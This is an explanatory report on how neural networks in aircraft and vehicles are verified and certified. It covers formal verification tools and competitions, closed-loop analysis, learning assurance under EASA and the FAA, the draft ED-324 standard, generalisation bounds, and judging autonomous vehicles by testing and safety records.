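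The standard claim is that for every input x in a set X, the output f(x) lies in a set Y. For an aircraft collision avoidance system, X might contain every situation in which another aircraft is close and straight ahead, and Y every advisory except "clear of conflict". A verification tool proves the claim, finds a counterexample or runs out of time. Because a counterexample is a specific input, engineers can run it through the network, confirm the fault and add similar cases to the training data.

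### How the methods work

Consider a tiny network with one input x between −1 and 1, two neurons and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂

The output y is the absolute value of x, so its true range is 0 to 1. Suppose engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

One method, constraint solving, searches for values of x, h₁ and h₂ that satisfy the equations above but violate the property by making h₁ + h₂ greater than 1.5. If x is zero or more, h₁ = x and h₂ = 0, so the sum is at most 1. If x is negative, h₁ = 0 and h₂ = −x, and the sum is again at most 1. Neither case allows a violation, so the property holds.

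Neurons of this kind are called rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A large network has far too many combinations of cases for a solver to check them all. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues published a way to avoid checking most of them. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that their algorithm extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear constraints. It allows a neuron's input and output to be temporarily inconsistent, then fixes the inconsistencies one by one. It splits a neuron into its two cases only when necessary, and many neurons never need splitting.

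Another method, bound propagation, calculates how large and how small each neuron's output could be, layer by layer. In the example, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so y must lie between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove that y stays below 1.5. An output of 2 would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time, but simple intervals don't record that both neurons depend on the same x.

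Splitting the input range solves the problem. For x between 0 and 1, h₂ is always 0, so y lies between 0 and 1. For x between −1 and 0, h₁ is always 0, and y again lies between 0 and 1. Together the two halves give the true range. This method, called branch and bound, calculates bounds, splits any region where they are too loose, and repeats.

Tools can also use sloping lines instead of fixed numbers as bounds. Over the whole range, h₁ is never above (x + 1)/2 and h₂ is never above (1 − x)/2. When the tool adds these, x cancels out, leaving y ≤ 1 without any splitting. In deeper networks the bounds are somewhat loose at every layer, so splitting is still necessary, but much less often. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools combine linear bounds, calculated on graphics processors,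 with branch and bound.

No known method can verify every neural network quickly. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, note that verifying neural networks is NP-complete, a result that applies to ReLU networks. A computer can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but no known algorithm always finds one, or rules one out, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Such an algorithm exists only if P equals NP, which is an open question.

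Verifying a ReLU network is difficult because the network can represent a logic puzzle. If a, b and c are each 0 for false or 1 for true, the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c) equals 0 when all three are false and 1 otherwise, so a single neuron can represent "a or b or c". A tool that can verify any ReLU network can therefore solve any puzzle built from such statements. This difficulty concerns the hardest cases, and practical ones may be much easier. The 2026 competition included 100 puzzles encoded this way, each with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved them all.

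### Collision avoidance networks

The main test case for *Reluplex* was a prototype neural-network version of ACAS Xu. It consists of 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and produces a score for each of five turn advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. The researchers wrote ten properties, one of which is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching.

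Checking four of the properties on every network and the other six on one network each gives 186 problems. The original tool took between seconds and days per problem, and some runs never finished. In 2026 the competition allowed 116 seconds per problem, and three tools solved all 186, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47. A counterexample shows that a network breaks a stated rule, but it does not show that two aircraft would collide, because later advisories may correct a bad one.

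In 2023, Cong Liu, Darren Cofer and Denis Osipychev applied a later solver, Marabou, to a Boeing collision avoidance network that had learned by trial and error. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) summarises two of the findings. When the network's aircraft and an intruder were flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turned its aircraft away, as expected. But it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance used in the study.

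Traceability and code coverage would not have revealed this fault. Cofer considers the central problem in certifying learned components to be showing that training has introduced no unintended behaviour. Solvers help only with behaviour that someone has thought to check. The researchers found this fault because they checked cases with oncoming aircraft. A proof of ten properties does not show what the network does in situations that none of the ten describes.

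### From one decision to a whole manoeuvre

Proving a property of a single output also does not show that the machine stays safe over time, which is what engineers care about. Each output changes the machine's motion, which changes the next input. Closed-loop verification therefore analyses the network together with equations for the machine's motion.

The tool starts with a set of possible states, such as every combination of position and speed within stated ranges. It bounds the network's commands over that set, then uses the equations of motion to calculate a new set that contains every state the vehicle could reach by the next command. It repeats this until the end of the manoeuvre. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the manoeuvre is safe for every starting state in the first set.

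Small overestimates accumulate. Suppose a drone is up to 1 metre to either side of its path, and its controller halves the error at every step. After five steps the drone is within about 3 centimetres of the path. A crude tool calculates that the position lies between −1 and 1 and the correction between −0.5 and 0.5. If it treats the two as unrelated, its range for the new position is −1.5 to 1.5, and after five steps its bound is 7.6 metres to either side. Better tools keep a formula for how the correction depends on the position, but some overestimate remains and grows with every step.

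ARCH-COMP, an annual comparison of closed-loop tools, shows what is currently possible. In one of its problems, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car that is following another at about 30 metres per second. The gap is between 79 and 100 metres when the leading car starts to brake at 2 metres per second squared. For the next five seconds, the gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds, or about 52 metres at the initial speed. All four tools in the 2026 edition proved that it does, each in under four seconds.

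In another problem, an aircraft is descending towards an intruder about 130 feet below it. A set of nine small networks issues a climb or descent advisory every second, and the aircraft must stay more than 100 feet from the intruder's altitude for ten seconds. At a descent rate of 22.5 feet per second, two tools proved that the aircraft stays clear if the pilot always responds with the middle of the permitted accelerations, but found a violation if the pilot always chooses the worst one. The aircraft is safe in both cases at 19.5 feet per second and in neither at 25.5. The tools checked only these fixed ways of responding, so the proofs don't cover a pilot who varies between them.

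Proofs are much harder for more complicated vehicles. A small quadrotor drone has 12 state variables, and its network has three layers of 64 neurons. The task was to prove that the drone would reach and hold a set altitude from anywhere in a region 0.8 metres across. One tool did this in 33 seconds. Another divided the starting region into 1,024 boxes and took 58 minutes. A third succeeded only after the researchers made the region a hundred times narrower in every dimension. Nobody solved a spacecraft docking problem in which the speed limit depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. The controller appears safe in simulations, but the calculated sets of states it could reach are too large to prove it.

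Sasaki and colleagues point out that none of the networks in the comparison has more than 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers. The comparison used the same 12 problems as in 2025 and produced essentially the same answers, although one tool became considerably faster.

The way a network is trained can make it easier to verify. Researchers trained two controllers of the same size to drive a robot around an obstacle. They trained one in the ordinary way and the other on whole sets of possible states at once. One tool verified the first in 412 seconds and the second in 2.3 seconds.

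*Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) proposed closed-loop analysis of ACAS Xu as a standard problem because researchers usually checked only the system's individual outputs. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (2023) covers five of the 45 networks and the logic that switches between them, for aircraft at the same altitude. The aircraft remained safe in every scenario the researchers proposed, even with some uncertainty about its initial position. This result is more useful for a safety argument than a list of properties of single outputs, but it applies only to those scenarios.

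These calculations cover a few seconds or minutes. To cover unlimited time, researchers can train a second network to act as the safety function h that some guards use. They must then prove, for every state in the stated range, that no state the network classes as safe violates a constraint and that the controller never takes the machine from a safe state to an unsafe one. This could give guards a safety function for vehicles too complicated for a hand-written formula. The 2026 competition included 12 of these networks, for machines with two to six state variables. Three tools handled all 12, proving six correct and finding counterexamples for the other six. Small controllers verified in this way could also serve as the fallback behind a guard.

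### How large a network the tools can handle

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for tools that check a network on its own, has grown quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe an edition with eight teams and 16 problem sets in the main track. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 24 sets, containing 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent. It proved 1,982 properties and found 1,182 counterexamples. Some of its results were:

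| Network | Adjustable numbers | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photo classifier, 200 categories | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
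| VGG-16 photo classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Almost a third of the problems concern a tiny sentence classifier, and the winner solved all of them, which raises its overall figure. Without them its share is 91 per cent. However, the designers of several image problems removed the easy cases in advance, which would tend to lower the winner's score.

Larger networks are not always harder to verify. The tool did worse on vision transformers with about 70,000 adjustable numbers than on VGG-16, which has 138 million. Transformers, the type of network behind most large language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. There were also few VGG-16 problems, and some allowed changes to only one pixel.

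Bloomfield and Rushby say that the networks in systems such as self-driving cars have millions or even billions of weights. A network with a billion weights would be about seven times as large as VGG-16 and 77,000 times as large as an ACAS Xu network. The gap is even wider for closed-loop verification, because no network in the ARCH-COMP problems has more than 1,000 neurons. Zheng and colleagues conclude that direct verification of large general-purpose networks faces severe problems of scale and specification.

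Engineers also have to trust the verification tool, which is complicated software. In the competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the judges counted as incorrect. The winner gave one and the tool in fourth place gave 94. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems and had no answers counted as incorrect. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8. A good competition result is some evidence that a tool is correct, but an aviation authority would probably want more. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to output their proofs, so that a much simpler program could check each one.

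Most tools reason about exact numbers, but computers round at every step. In 2026 the organisers tightened the rules for accepting counterexamples, but they acknowledge that the verdict can still depend on the software and hardware running the network when an output is extremely close to a limit. Engineers can allow for this with an error budget, by proving that the trained network stays inside the limit by at least the largest change in its output that installation can cause.

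### Why robustness is not correct perception

For images, researchers most often prove robustness to small changes. They take one photograph, let the brightness of every pixel vary by up to ε, and use a tool to try to prove that no combination of these changes alters the network's answer. A common choice of ε is 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale.

The proof matters because tiny changes can fool networks. Two of the three traffic sign networks in the competition recognised over 95 per cent of German road signs in ordinary tests. But no tool proved robustness in any of the 45 problems, which allowed changes of 1 to 15 brightness steps, and the winning tool found counterexamples in 36 of them.

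A robust network can still be wrong, for example if it classifies a pedestrian as a litter bin in every slightly altered version of a photograph. The proof also covers only images that differ slightly from one photograph, and when a pedestrian takes a step, thousands of pixels can change by far more than 1/255. One set of problems in the competition concerns an indoor robot whose camera moves slightly. The tools did very well, and the best solved 99 problems out of 100, but the camera movements were only about 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees.

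Some researchers state more meaningful properties by training a second network to generate camera images from a few understandable quantities, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead, and numbers that vary the surroundings. They connect this generator to the perception network and verify the combined network. The tool can then check a claim such as "if the vehicle is 20 metres away, the estimate is between 19 and 21 metres" for every image the generator can produce at that distance. In the 2026 competition, the best tools solved 20 of 21 such problems, proving the property in eight and finding counterexamples in 12. This method lets engineers specify part of what a perception network should do, although nobody has a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like. The proof covers only generated images, so it holds on the road only if the generator can produce everything relevant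 that the camera might see.

Networks trained to be provably robust are also less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained networks to be easy to verify and tested them on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. One network labelled 83.5 per cent of the test images correctly, and a tool could prove it both correct and robust to brightness changes of 2/255 for 66 per cent. For changes of 8/255, a similar network labelled 57.2 per cent correctly and was provably correct and robust for 35.5 per cent. Ordinary networks label well over 90 per cent of these images correctly. A carmaker would probably not accept so many extra mistakes in exchange for a guarantee about tiny changes in brightness.

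For these reasons, Cofer sees the best prospects in networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs, each with a known minimum and maximum. He thinks such networks could support even the most critical aircraft functions if engineers also control the data and training rigorously. The estimator of remaining part life in the table is a simpler use. Its designers at Collins Aerospace check that its estimate stays stable when sensor readings vary, moves in the right direction as they change, and falls within an expected range under stated conditions. Learning is most useful for image recognition, but verification is also hardest there because the networks are huge and the requirements unclear.

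### What every proof assumes

Even a complete closed-loop proof is about a mathematical model of a machine. According to Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, the real machine has the proven property if the model has it and if the assumptions connecting the model to the real machine and its surroundings are true. The proof establishes only the first condition, so engineers have to establish the second by measurement, testing or argument.

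The car-following proof assumes that the leading car brakes at 2 metres per second squared, although a car on a dry road can brake more than three times as hard. It also assumes that the equations describe both cars accurately, including the air drag, and that the network receives the true distance and speeds. If the radar confuses the car ahead with one in the next lane, the network may behave exactly as the proof predicts but respond to the wrong car.

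Li and colleagues examined 104 research papers from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and runtime assurance, and extracted 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions. Safety was the most common guarantee, but it often held only from certain starting conditions. Authors often left assumptions about sensing and perception vague, and they rarely stated assumptions about the neural networks explicitly. The survey leaves out research on security, real-time scheduling and interaction with people, which would add further assumptions. Its results also apply to guards, since a quarter of the papers were about runtime assurance.

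Engineers can include some assumptions in the proof. If the radar may be wrong by up to 1 metre, they can require the property to hold for every reading within 1 metre of the true distance. This makes the proof harder, because the sets are larger, and somebody still has to justify the 1 metre figure. Zheng and colleagues suggest writing such figures into a contract between components. For example, the contract could specify that the perception component measures distance to within 1 metre in stated weather, and engineers would verify the controller on that assumption. The proof then involves only the controller, which may be small enough for current tools. But the evidence that the perception component meets the contract usually consists of statistics from test data, so the argument for the whole car can be no stronger than those statistics.

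Li and colleagues want researchers to state assumptions precisely enough to test. Software in the car could then monitor some of them during a journey. For example, it could detect that the leading car is braking harder than 2 metres per second squared, and treat the proof as no longer valid. Many guarantees also assume that the camera images resemble the training data, and the software would have much more difficulty detecting when they no longer do.

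## Controlling the data and the training process

The images engineers collect for training largely determine how closely the training data will resemble camera images in service. People can review this data, the training procedure and the tests of the finished network, even though nobody can review the network's weights line by line. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, has based its approach to learned components on this kind of review.

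Aviation Today (2021) reported that EASA wanted to shift assurance to the correctness and completeness of the data, and to the learning and its verification, an approach the agency called learning assurance. EASA thought the main difficulty would be guaranteeing that a network trained on a sample of data performs well enough on data it has not seen. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote the agency's current definition, under which developers take planned and systematic steps to show that they have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, and must generalise and withstand disturbances well enough for its use.

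In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) argues that the effort put into controlling the data and training should match both the danger and how far people rely on the system.

A joint committee of two aviation standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, is turning learning assurance into an industry standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. The committee began by reviewing existing standards in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). It later explained its position to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in a presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). Because nobody can trace a trained network's weights to requirements, the committee keeps the existing standards for the rest of the aircraft and adds a layer for the learned part.

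### From requirements to a trained network

Engineers usually draw aircraft development as a V. They work down the left side from requirements through design to code, then up the right side from tests of single parts to tests of the whole system. For learned components, EASA and the committee join two Vs into a W. In one V, engineers write requirements for the component, collect data, train a network and check it on ordinary computers. In the other, they install the network in the aircraft's own software and hardware and test the complete system.

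Suppose a network has to estimate the fuel in a wing tank from several level probes, the temperature, and the aircraft's pitch and roll. Fuel runs to one side when the aircraft banks, so the probes disagree, and converting their readings into kilograms is awkward. (The figures for this example are invented.)

As with any system, engineers start by identifying the hazards. The crew may land early if the fuel estimate is too low, or run out of fuel if it is too high. Engineers might therefore require that the estimate never exceed the true amount by more than 100 kilograms while pitch stays within 15 degrees and roll within 30. Reviewers then check that the requirements are correct and complete, and might notice, for example, that none covers a broken probe. The requirements apply to the network together with the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs, since a badly scaled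 input can do as much harm as a badly trained network. EASA and the committee treat the network and this code as one unit, called the machine learning constituent.

Next, engineers turn the operating conditions into requirements for the data. EASA's objectives require developers to verify, among other things, that the data is complete, accurate and correctly labeled. In the example, the state of the tank depends on the amount of fuel, the pitch, the roll and the temperature. If engineers divide each of these into 50 bands, there are 50⁴ = 6.25 million combinations, and a simulator that calculates 1,000 a second can cover them all in under two hours. Counting the examples for each combination would reveal gaps, such as a nearly empty tank in a steep turn, which is risky for test pilots to fly. Checks can also catch pounds recorded as kilograms, or records in both the training set and the test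 set.

Camera images are much harder, because nobody can divide them into bands like this. On a panel described in *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air taxi company Joby Aviation said that developers must prove that their data represent the weather, lighting, geometry and everything else that defines the aircraft's surroundings. He called this hard but manageable. Cofer has suggested that developers could script scenes, generate images from the scripts, and measure completeness in scenarios instead of pixels. Somebody still has to list the features of a scene that matter. A data set might include every kind of weather and every type of runway, but if all the photographs of blocked runways came from one airport, the network could learn to recognise the airport instead of the blockage.

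Training can go wrong even with good data. The network may memorise its examples, or the engineers may stop the training too early. In the fuel example, the loss function might penalise high and low estimates equally, although the high ones are much more dangerous. Reviewing the design choices can catch this mistake. To detect memorisation, engineers measure the error on a separate validation set, which they also use to choose between candidate networks. They record the data, settings and software behind each version, so that an auditor can trace a strange output to a particular training run. EASA requires developers to qualify the training software (show that it is trustworthy) only if they use it as part of their evidence. It would prefer them to rely on that software as little as possible and concentrate on the frozen network it produces.

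Engineers then verify the trained network on test data that was not used to train or select it. They also look for unintended behaviour in the areas Cofer identifies. Generalisation concerns inputs between the training examples. Stability concerns small disturbances around an example, which should not change the output much. Robustness, as Cofer uses the word, concerns inputs near the edge of the operating conditions. For the fuel network, these checks could reveal an estimate that jumps by 300 kilograms when one probe reading changes by a millimetre.

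### How far test results generalise

EASA also asks developers for generalisation bounds, which are numerical limits on how much worse a network could perform on new inputs than on the inputs they used to develop or test it. For simple networks, engineers can sometimes calculate a limit that holds for every input. If the error is at most e at every tested point, no input is further than r from a tested point, and the error changes by at most K per unit of distance, then the error is never more than

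e + K·r

Suppose engineers test the fuel network at every second degree of roll and find errors of up to 40 kilograms. If one degree of roll can change the error by at most 15 kilograms, the error at any angle in between is at most 40 + 15 × 1 = 55 kilograms, with everything else held constant. Cofer lists this kind of analysis, which uses the network's rate of change to bound its outputs between data points, among the available tools. Cofer also suggests rounding each input to the nearest training example, so that the network never has to generalise. Both methods need closely spaced examples, which is realistic for four quantities but infeasible for the millions of numbers in an image.

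For images, engineers have to use statistics. One textbook bound starts from the error rate on n training examples. If the weights take up k bits of memory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true error rate exceeds the training error rate by no more than

√((k·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

A small network with 1,000 weights of 8 bits each has k = 8,000. With 10 million simulated examples and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 1.7 percentage points, which is useful. For a camera network with a million such weights and 100,000 images, the bound is about 527 percentage points, which is worthless because an error rate can't exceed 100 per cent. Researchers have derived tighter bounds, but a large network can still fit its training examples in a vast number of ways, most of which may fail on new inputs.

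A separate test set avoids this problem. If the engineers finalize the network before they look at the test data, the term with k disappears, and 100,000 test images give a bound of about 0.5 percentage points for a network of any size. The calculation assumes that the test images are a random sample of what the camera will see in service. The bound also applies only to the overall error rate, so a network could meet it and still fail every time in a rare condition, such as low sun on a wet runway.

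EASA sponsored a research project, MLEAP, to investigate practical methods for showing that data are complete and that models generalise and are robust. The need for such a project suggests that this part of the process is unsettled, even though the objective is easy to state.

### From the trained network to the aircraft

EASA expects developers to document every change they make when they move the network to the aircraft's computer, and to show that none makes the network behave worse. Comparing the installed network with the trained one catches rounding and overflow errors, and Valot and colleagues' error budget limits the total error. The draft standard requires engineers to make this comparison in the context of the whole system or software, because checks on individual hardware or software items are not enough. If the manufacturer later changes the chip, the earlier approval does not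 automatically carry over, and engineers must work out which checks the change affects and repeat them.

Tests of the complete fuel system can then reveal mistakes where the parts connect, such as the aircraft sending its roll angle in radians to a network trained on degrees. They can also expose wrong assumptions about the environment. For instance, vibration in flight might make the fuel foam around the probes, when neither the simulator nor the ground test rig produced foam.

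### A network that recommends cruising altitudes

Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, has worked through these questions with the FAA for a real product. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests the best altitudes to pilots. A conventional algorithm can do this but needs a lot of computation, so Collins replaced it with a compact neural network. Kyle Ford, a Collins engineer, told the panel described by Evans that the function offered no new capability and that Collins chose it to test the route to certification.

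The function only makes recommendations, and the pilot decides whether to follow them, so it was assigned to design assurance level D, which covers functions whose failure would have only minor effects. Collins and the FAA could therefore work out, with little risk to flights, what kinds of evidence a neural network needs.

Collins gave the FAA a white paper describing the network's design, intended use and operational design domain, how engineers had collected and prepared the data, and how they had trained the network, including the tools and settings. It also included test results for accuracy, reliability and compliance with the function's requirements. After more than a year of work with Collins, the FAA approved an issue paper, which it uses to settle how an unusual design can comply with existing rules. The agreed method covers several technical standard orders, which set minimum performance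 standards for aircraft equipment. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA did not relax its demands on the network just because it was one part of a larger program.

This evidence is close to what Cofer, who also works at Collins, suggested in 2023 for functions at level D. Engineers at this level treat software as a black box and test whether it meets its requirements. They have to show very little about its inner workings and nothing about unintended functions. Cofer thought that for a network they might also need to state the operational design domain, provide the training and verification data, and describe the basic architecture.

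The case shows that a developer and a regulator can agree on how to certify a neural network under existing US rules. It gives much less support for using networks in critical functions. Collins had a conventional algorithm that could supply the right answer for any input, which nobody has for recognising pedestrians or obstacles. A pilot can also ignore a poor altitude suggestion. Most importantly, level D doesn't require developers to rule out unintended behaviour, which is the hardest thing to do for a network. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom is Cofer, don't publish the network's size or test results, so outsiders can't judge how good the evidence was.

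*Machine-Learning for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, from the Technical University of Munich, reports that even a perception network, used to recognise runway signs, met every level D objective of the existing standards.

### Why levels A and B are excluded

EASA initially accepts learned components only at level C or below, and only if developers trained them on labelled examples before installation. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute the limit to the lack of operational experience and of accepted assurance techniques. The first issue of ED-324 has the same limit, because the committee writing it, which includes regulators, could not agree on guidance for levels A and B. Developers must first analyse the hazards, and they cannot use the standard if the analysis results in a level above C. The committee describes the limit as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology.

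The ceiling depends on how much harm a failure could do, not on how hard the network is to check. The same limit therefore applies to a huge camera network and to a small network with four numerical inputs, about which engineers may be able to prove nearly everything they need. Cofer would allow simple networks even at level A, if developers can justify the absence of unintended behaviour by proof, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense data. Distinguishing networks by how hard they are to check seems technically better, but a regulator with almost no experience of learned components in service has reason to begin where mistakes would do less harm.

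The standard has taken longer than planned. The first ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026. The committee's EUROCAE web page, *WG-114*, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information, worked examples and a study of what the standard would need to cover reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

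EASA is also writing binding rules. In November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA drafted them in response to the EU's AI Act and expects them to maintain the current level of safety. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that, as of September, EASA had yet to publish its responses or the second proposal.

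In June 2026 EASA also released a draft of its third concept paper, which is non-binding guidance, and accepted comments until 12 August. The draft extends the agency's work to reinforcement learning and to symbolic AI, which follows explicit rules. It also covers what EASA calls advanced automation, in which the human user may be far away or absent (EASA, 2026). EASA is therefore exploring machines that may have no human to catch errors, but the industry standard it hopes to rely on still excludes the most critical functions.

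### Evidence about the process or about the finished model

The FAA is less enthusiastic about ED-324. It objects that the draft emphasises how developers build a network over how the installed network performs. EASA prefers to write general guidance before it approves products, whereas the FAA wants to learn from individual products and standardise later. In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics of a trained model. It expects developers to set requirements for each and show that the deployed system meets them. Applied to the fuel network, with invented figures, they might look like this:

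| Characteristic | What the FAA means by it | Fuel network |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the data | Within 40 kg of the measured amount |
| Behaviour | What the model outputs inside and outside its operational design domain | Estimates at 20 degrees of roll, and at 60 |
| Expected error | Statistical size of the error in use | 25 kg on average |
| Level of confidence | Statistical assessment of how good an output is | 99 per cent confidence of an error below 60 kg |
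| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes slightly | At most 2 kg per millimetre of probe reading |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Examples in all 6.25 million combinations |

Ford takes a similar view to the FAA and says that engineers should verify a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever technology it uses. The AIA, the trade association of US aerospace manufacturers, also wants regulators to focus on end safety goals and to recognise each other's findings. Manufacturers have a commercial interest in this. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that if the two regulators disagree, companies will have to certify everything twice, and the cost would probably keep learned components off aircraft.

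One weakness of the FAA's list is that it calls a model's output intended if the input lies inside the operational design domain, and unintended if it lies outside. Cofer also looks for unintended behaviour inside the domain, between the training examples. If the Boeing network was within its domain when it failed to turn away from an oncoming aircraft, the FAA's definition would class that failure as intended behaviour, and engineers would have to catch it as an error under one of the list's other headings.

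The two positions are closer than the dispute suggests. The FAA's list includes the completeness of the data, and EASA requires the finished network to be tested on independent data. The committee told the FAA that its own standard is also based on performance, and that a deployed model, like any other software, is either correct or incorrect.

### Whether a good process makes a safe network

A team can follow every step of the W-shaped process and still produce an unsafe network. Two networks trained on the same data with the same settings but different random starting weights will differ. They may do equally well on the test set but disagree on an untested input. The records of the two training runs would be almost identical, so engineers could not tell from them which network is safer.

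Defenders of process point out that aviation has always worked this way. DO-178C consists largely of objectives for how people develop and check software. On a 2025 panel reported in Aerospace America's *Myths Busted*, Joby's Kim Wasson said that "systems are declared safe based on the ability to demonstrate processes". But reviewers of ordinary software can also read the code and understand why it meets the requirement, whereas reviewers of a learned component can read only its data, records and test results. Aviation also has decades of service experience with ordinary software developed this way, and hardly any with learned components. *ML meets aerospace*, a 2024 review by Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, reported that commercial aircraft contained no AI components, even in their entertainment systems.

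EASA's better reply is that nobody can separate a model's behaviour from the data and learning process behind it. For example, if some of the test images were also in the training set, a network could memorise them and score perfectly on them. An inspector who had only the finished network and the test set would probably not notice without records of where each image came from and how the engineers used it. The FAA prefers evidence about the finished model, but that evidence is therefore only as reliable as the process that produced the test data.

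This reply shows that a sound process is necessary, but not that it is enough. It is nearly enough for the fuel network, because the process ends with tests in every combination of conditions and a limit on the error between the tested points. The objection is strongest for perception, because the same process for a camera network ends with a score on a sample of images and a judgement that the sample was complete enough.

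Some researchers want developers to argue explicitly from their evidence to the claim that the system is safe, instead of working through a list of process objectives. In a 2026 report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues try this for a system that uses machine learning to align an aircraft with the runway. They use the Overarching Properties of intent, correctness and innocuity, as Bloomfield and Rushby do. Developers may support these properties with any evidence that makes the argument convincing. An explicit argument makes gaps easier to see, but it doesn't make innocuity easier to show for a large network.

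Standards outside aviation also rely on explicit arguments. AMLAS, which researchers at the University of York published in 2021, takes developers through stages much like those of the W, from safety requirements and data to deployment. They write part of an assurance case at each stage, so they have to explain why the data are adequate as well as record their checks. For cars, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800 in 2024. It covers data, training and testing, and also calls for an assurance argument. It adapts two existing standards to AI, one on faults in electronics and software and one on systems that work as designed but not well enough, such as a camera that misses a pedestrian in glare.

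UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is the least prescriptive about process. It lists the topics a safety case must address and lets developers choose their methods. Developers are also expected to define measurements that would show if a claim in the safety case were false, and to keep collecting them after the machine enters service.

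## Judging the machine by testing and its safety record

UL 4600 uses data from service to check a safety case. Some operators and road safety officials give the safety record much more weight, and they have a good argument. Society already judges human drivers this way. An examiner watches a new driver for about half an hour, nobody examines how the driver's brain works, and insurers and courts then judge the driver by what happens on the road. The public mostly cares how often people get hurt, and anyone can count injuries without understanding the network. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), complained in its *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026) that people expect autonomous vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

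A safety record also covers the whole machine in real traffic, including hazards that nobody wrote a requirement for and interactions between cars and cyclists that would stay unpredictable even if engineers could understand the network. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that because machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining assurance, the safety argument has to rely more on evidence from operation.

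A short driving test works for people because the examiner can assume, for instance, that someone who stops for a pedestrian in a raincoat will also stop for one in an animal costume, but nobody can assume this of a network. All the cars in a fleet also run the same network, so they share its faults. But thousands of cars running the same software build up a far longer record than any human driver can.

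### Scenario tests and simulation

Before a machine has a safety record, developers test it on scenarios. A scenario is a short sequence of events, such as a van stopping in the lane while a cyclist approaches from behind. Test drivers can stage some scenarios on a closed track, and simulators can run millions, including ones too dangerous to stage. By 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation.

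A large number of scenarios proves little unless they represent the driving that the machine will do. Developers can work through the operational design domain feature by feature, take cases from crash databases, and alter recordings of real drives, for example by making the van pull out a second later. They also need to know how common each kind of scenario is. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, therefore describe an operating domain as a probability distribution over scenarios, because two places can present the same situations at very different frequencies. The overall probability of failure per scenario is then

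P = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

where w is the share of scenarios of each kind and f is how often the machine fails in that kind.

No list of scenarios is complete, but engineers can estimate how much is missing. If they sort a million recorded encounters into kinds and find 200 kinds that occurred exactly once, the chance that the next encounter is of a new kind is about 200 in a million, or one in 5,000 (the Good–Turing estimate). A car with 100 encounters a day would meet a new kind about every 50 days. The estimate depends on how finely the engineers divide encounters into kinds, and it does not show whether the new kinds are dangerous.

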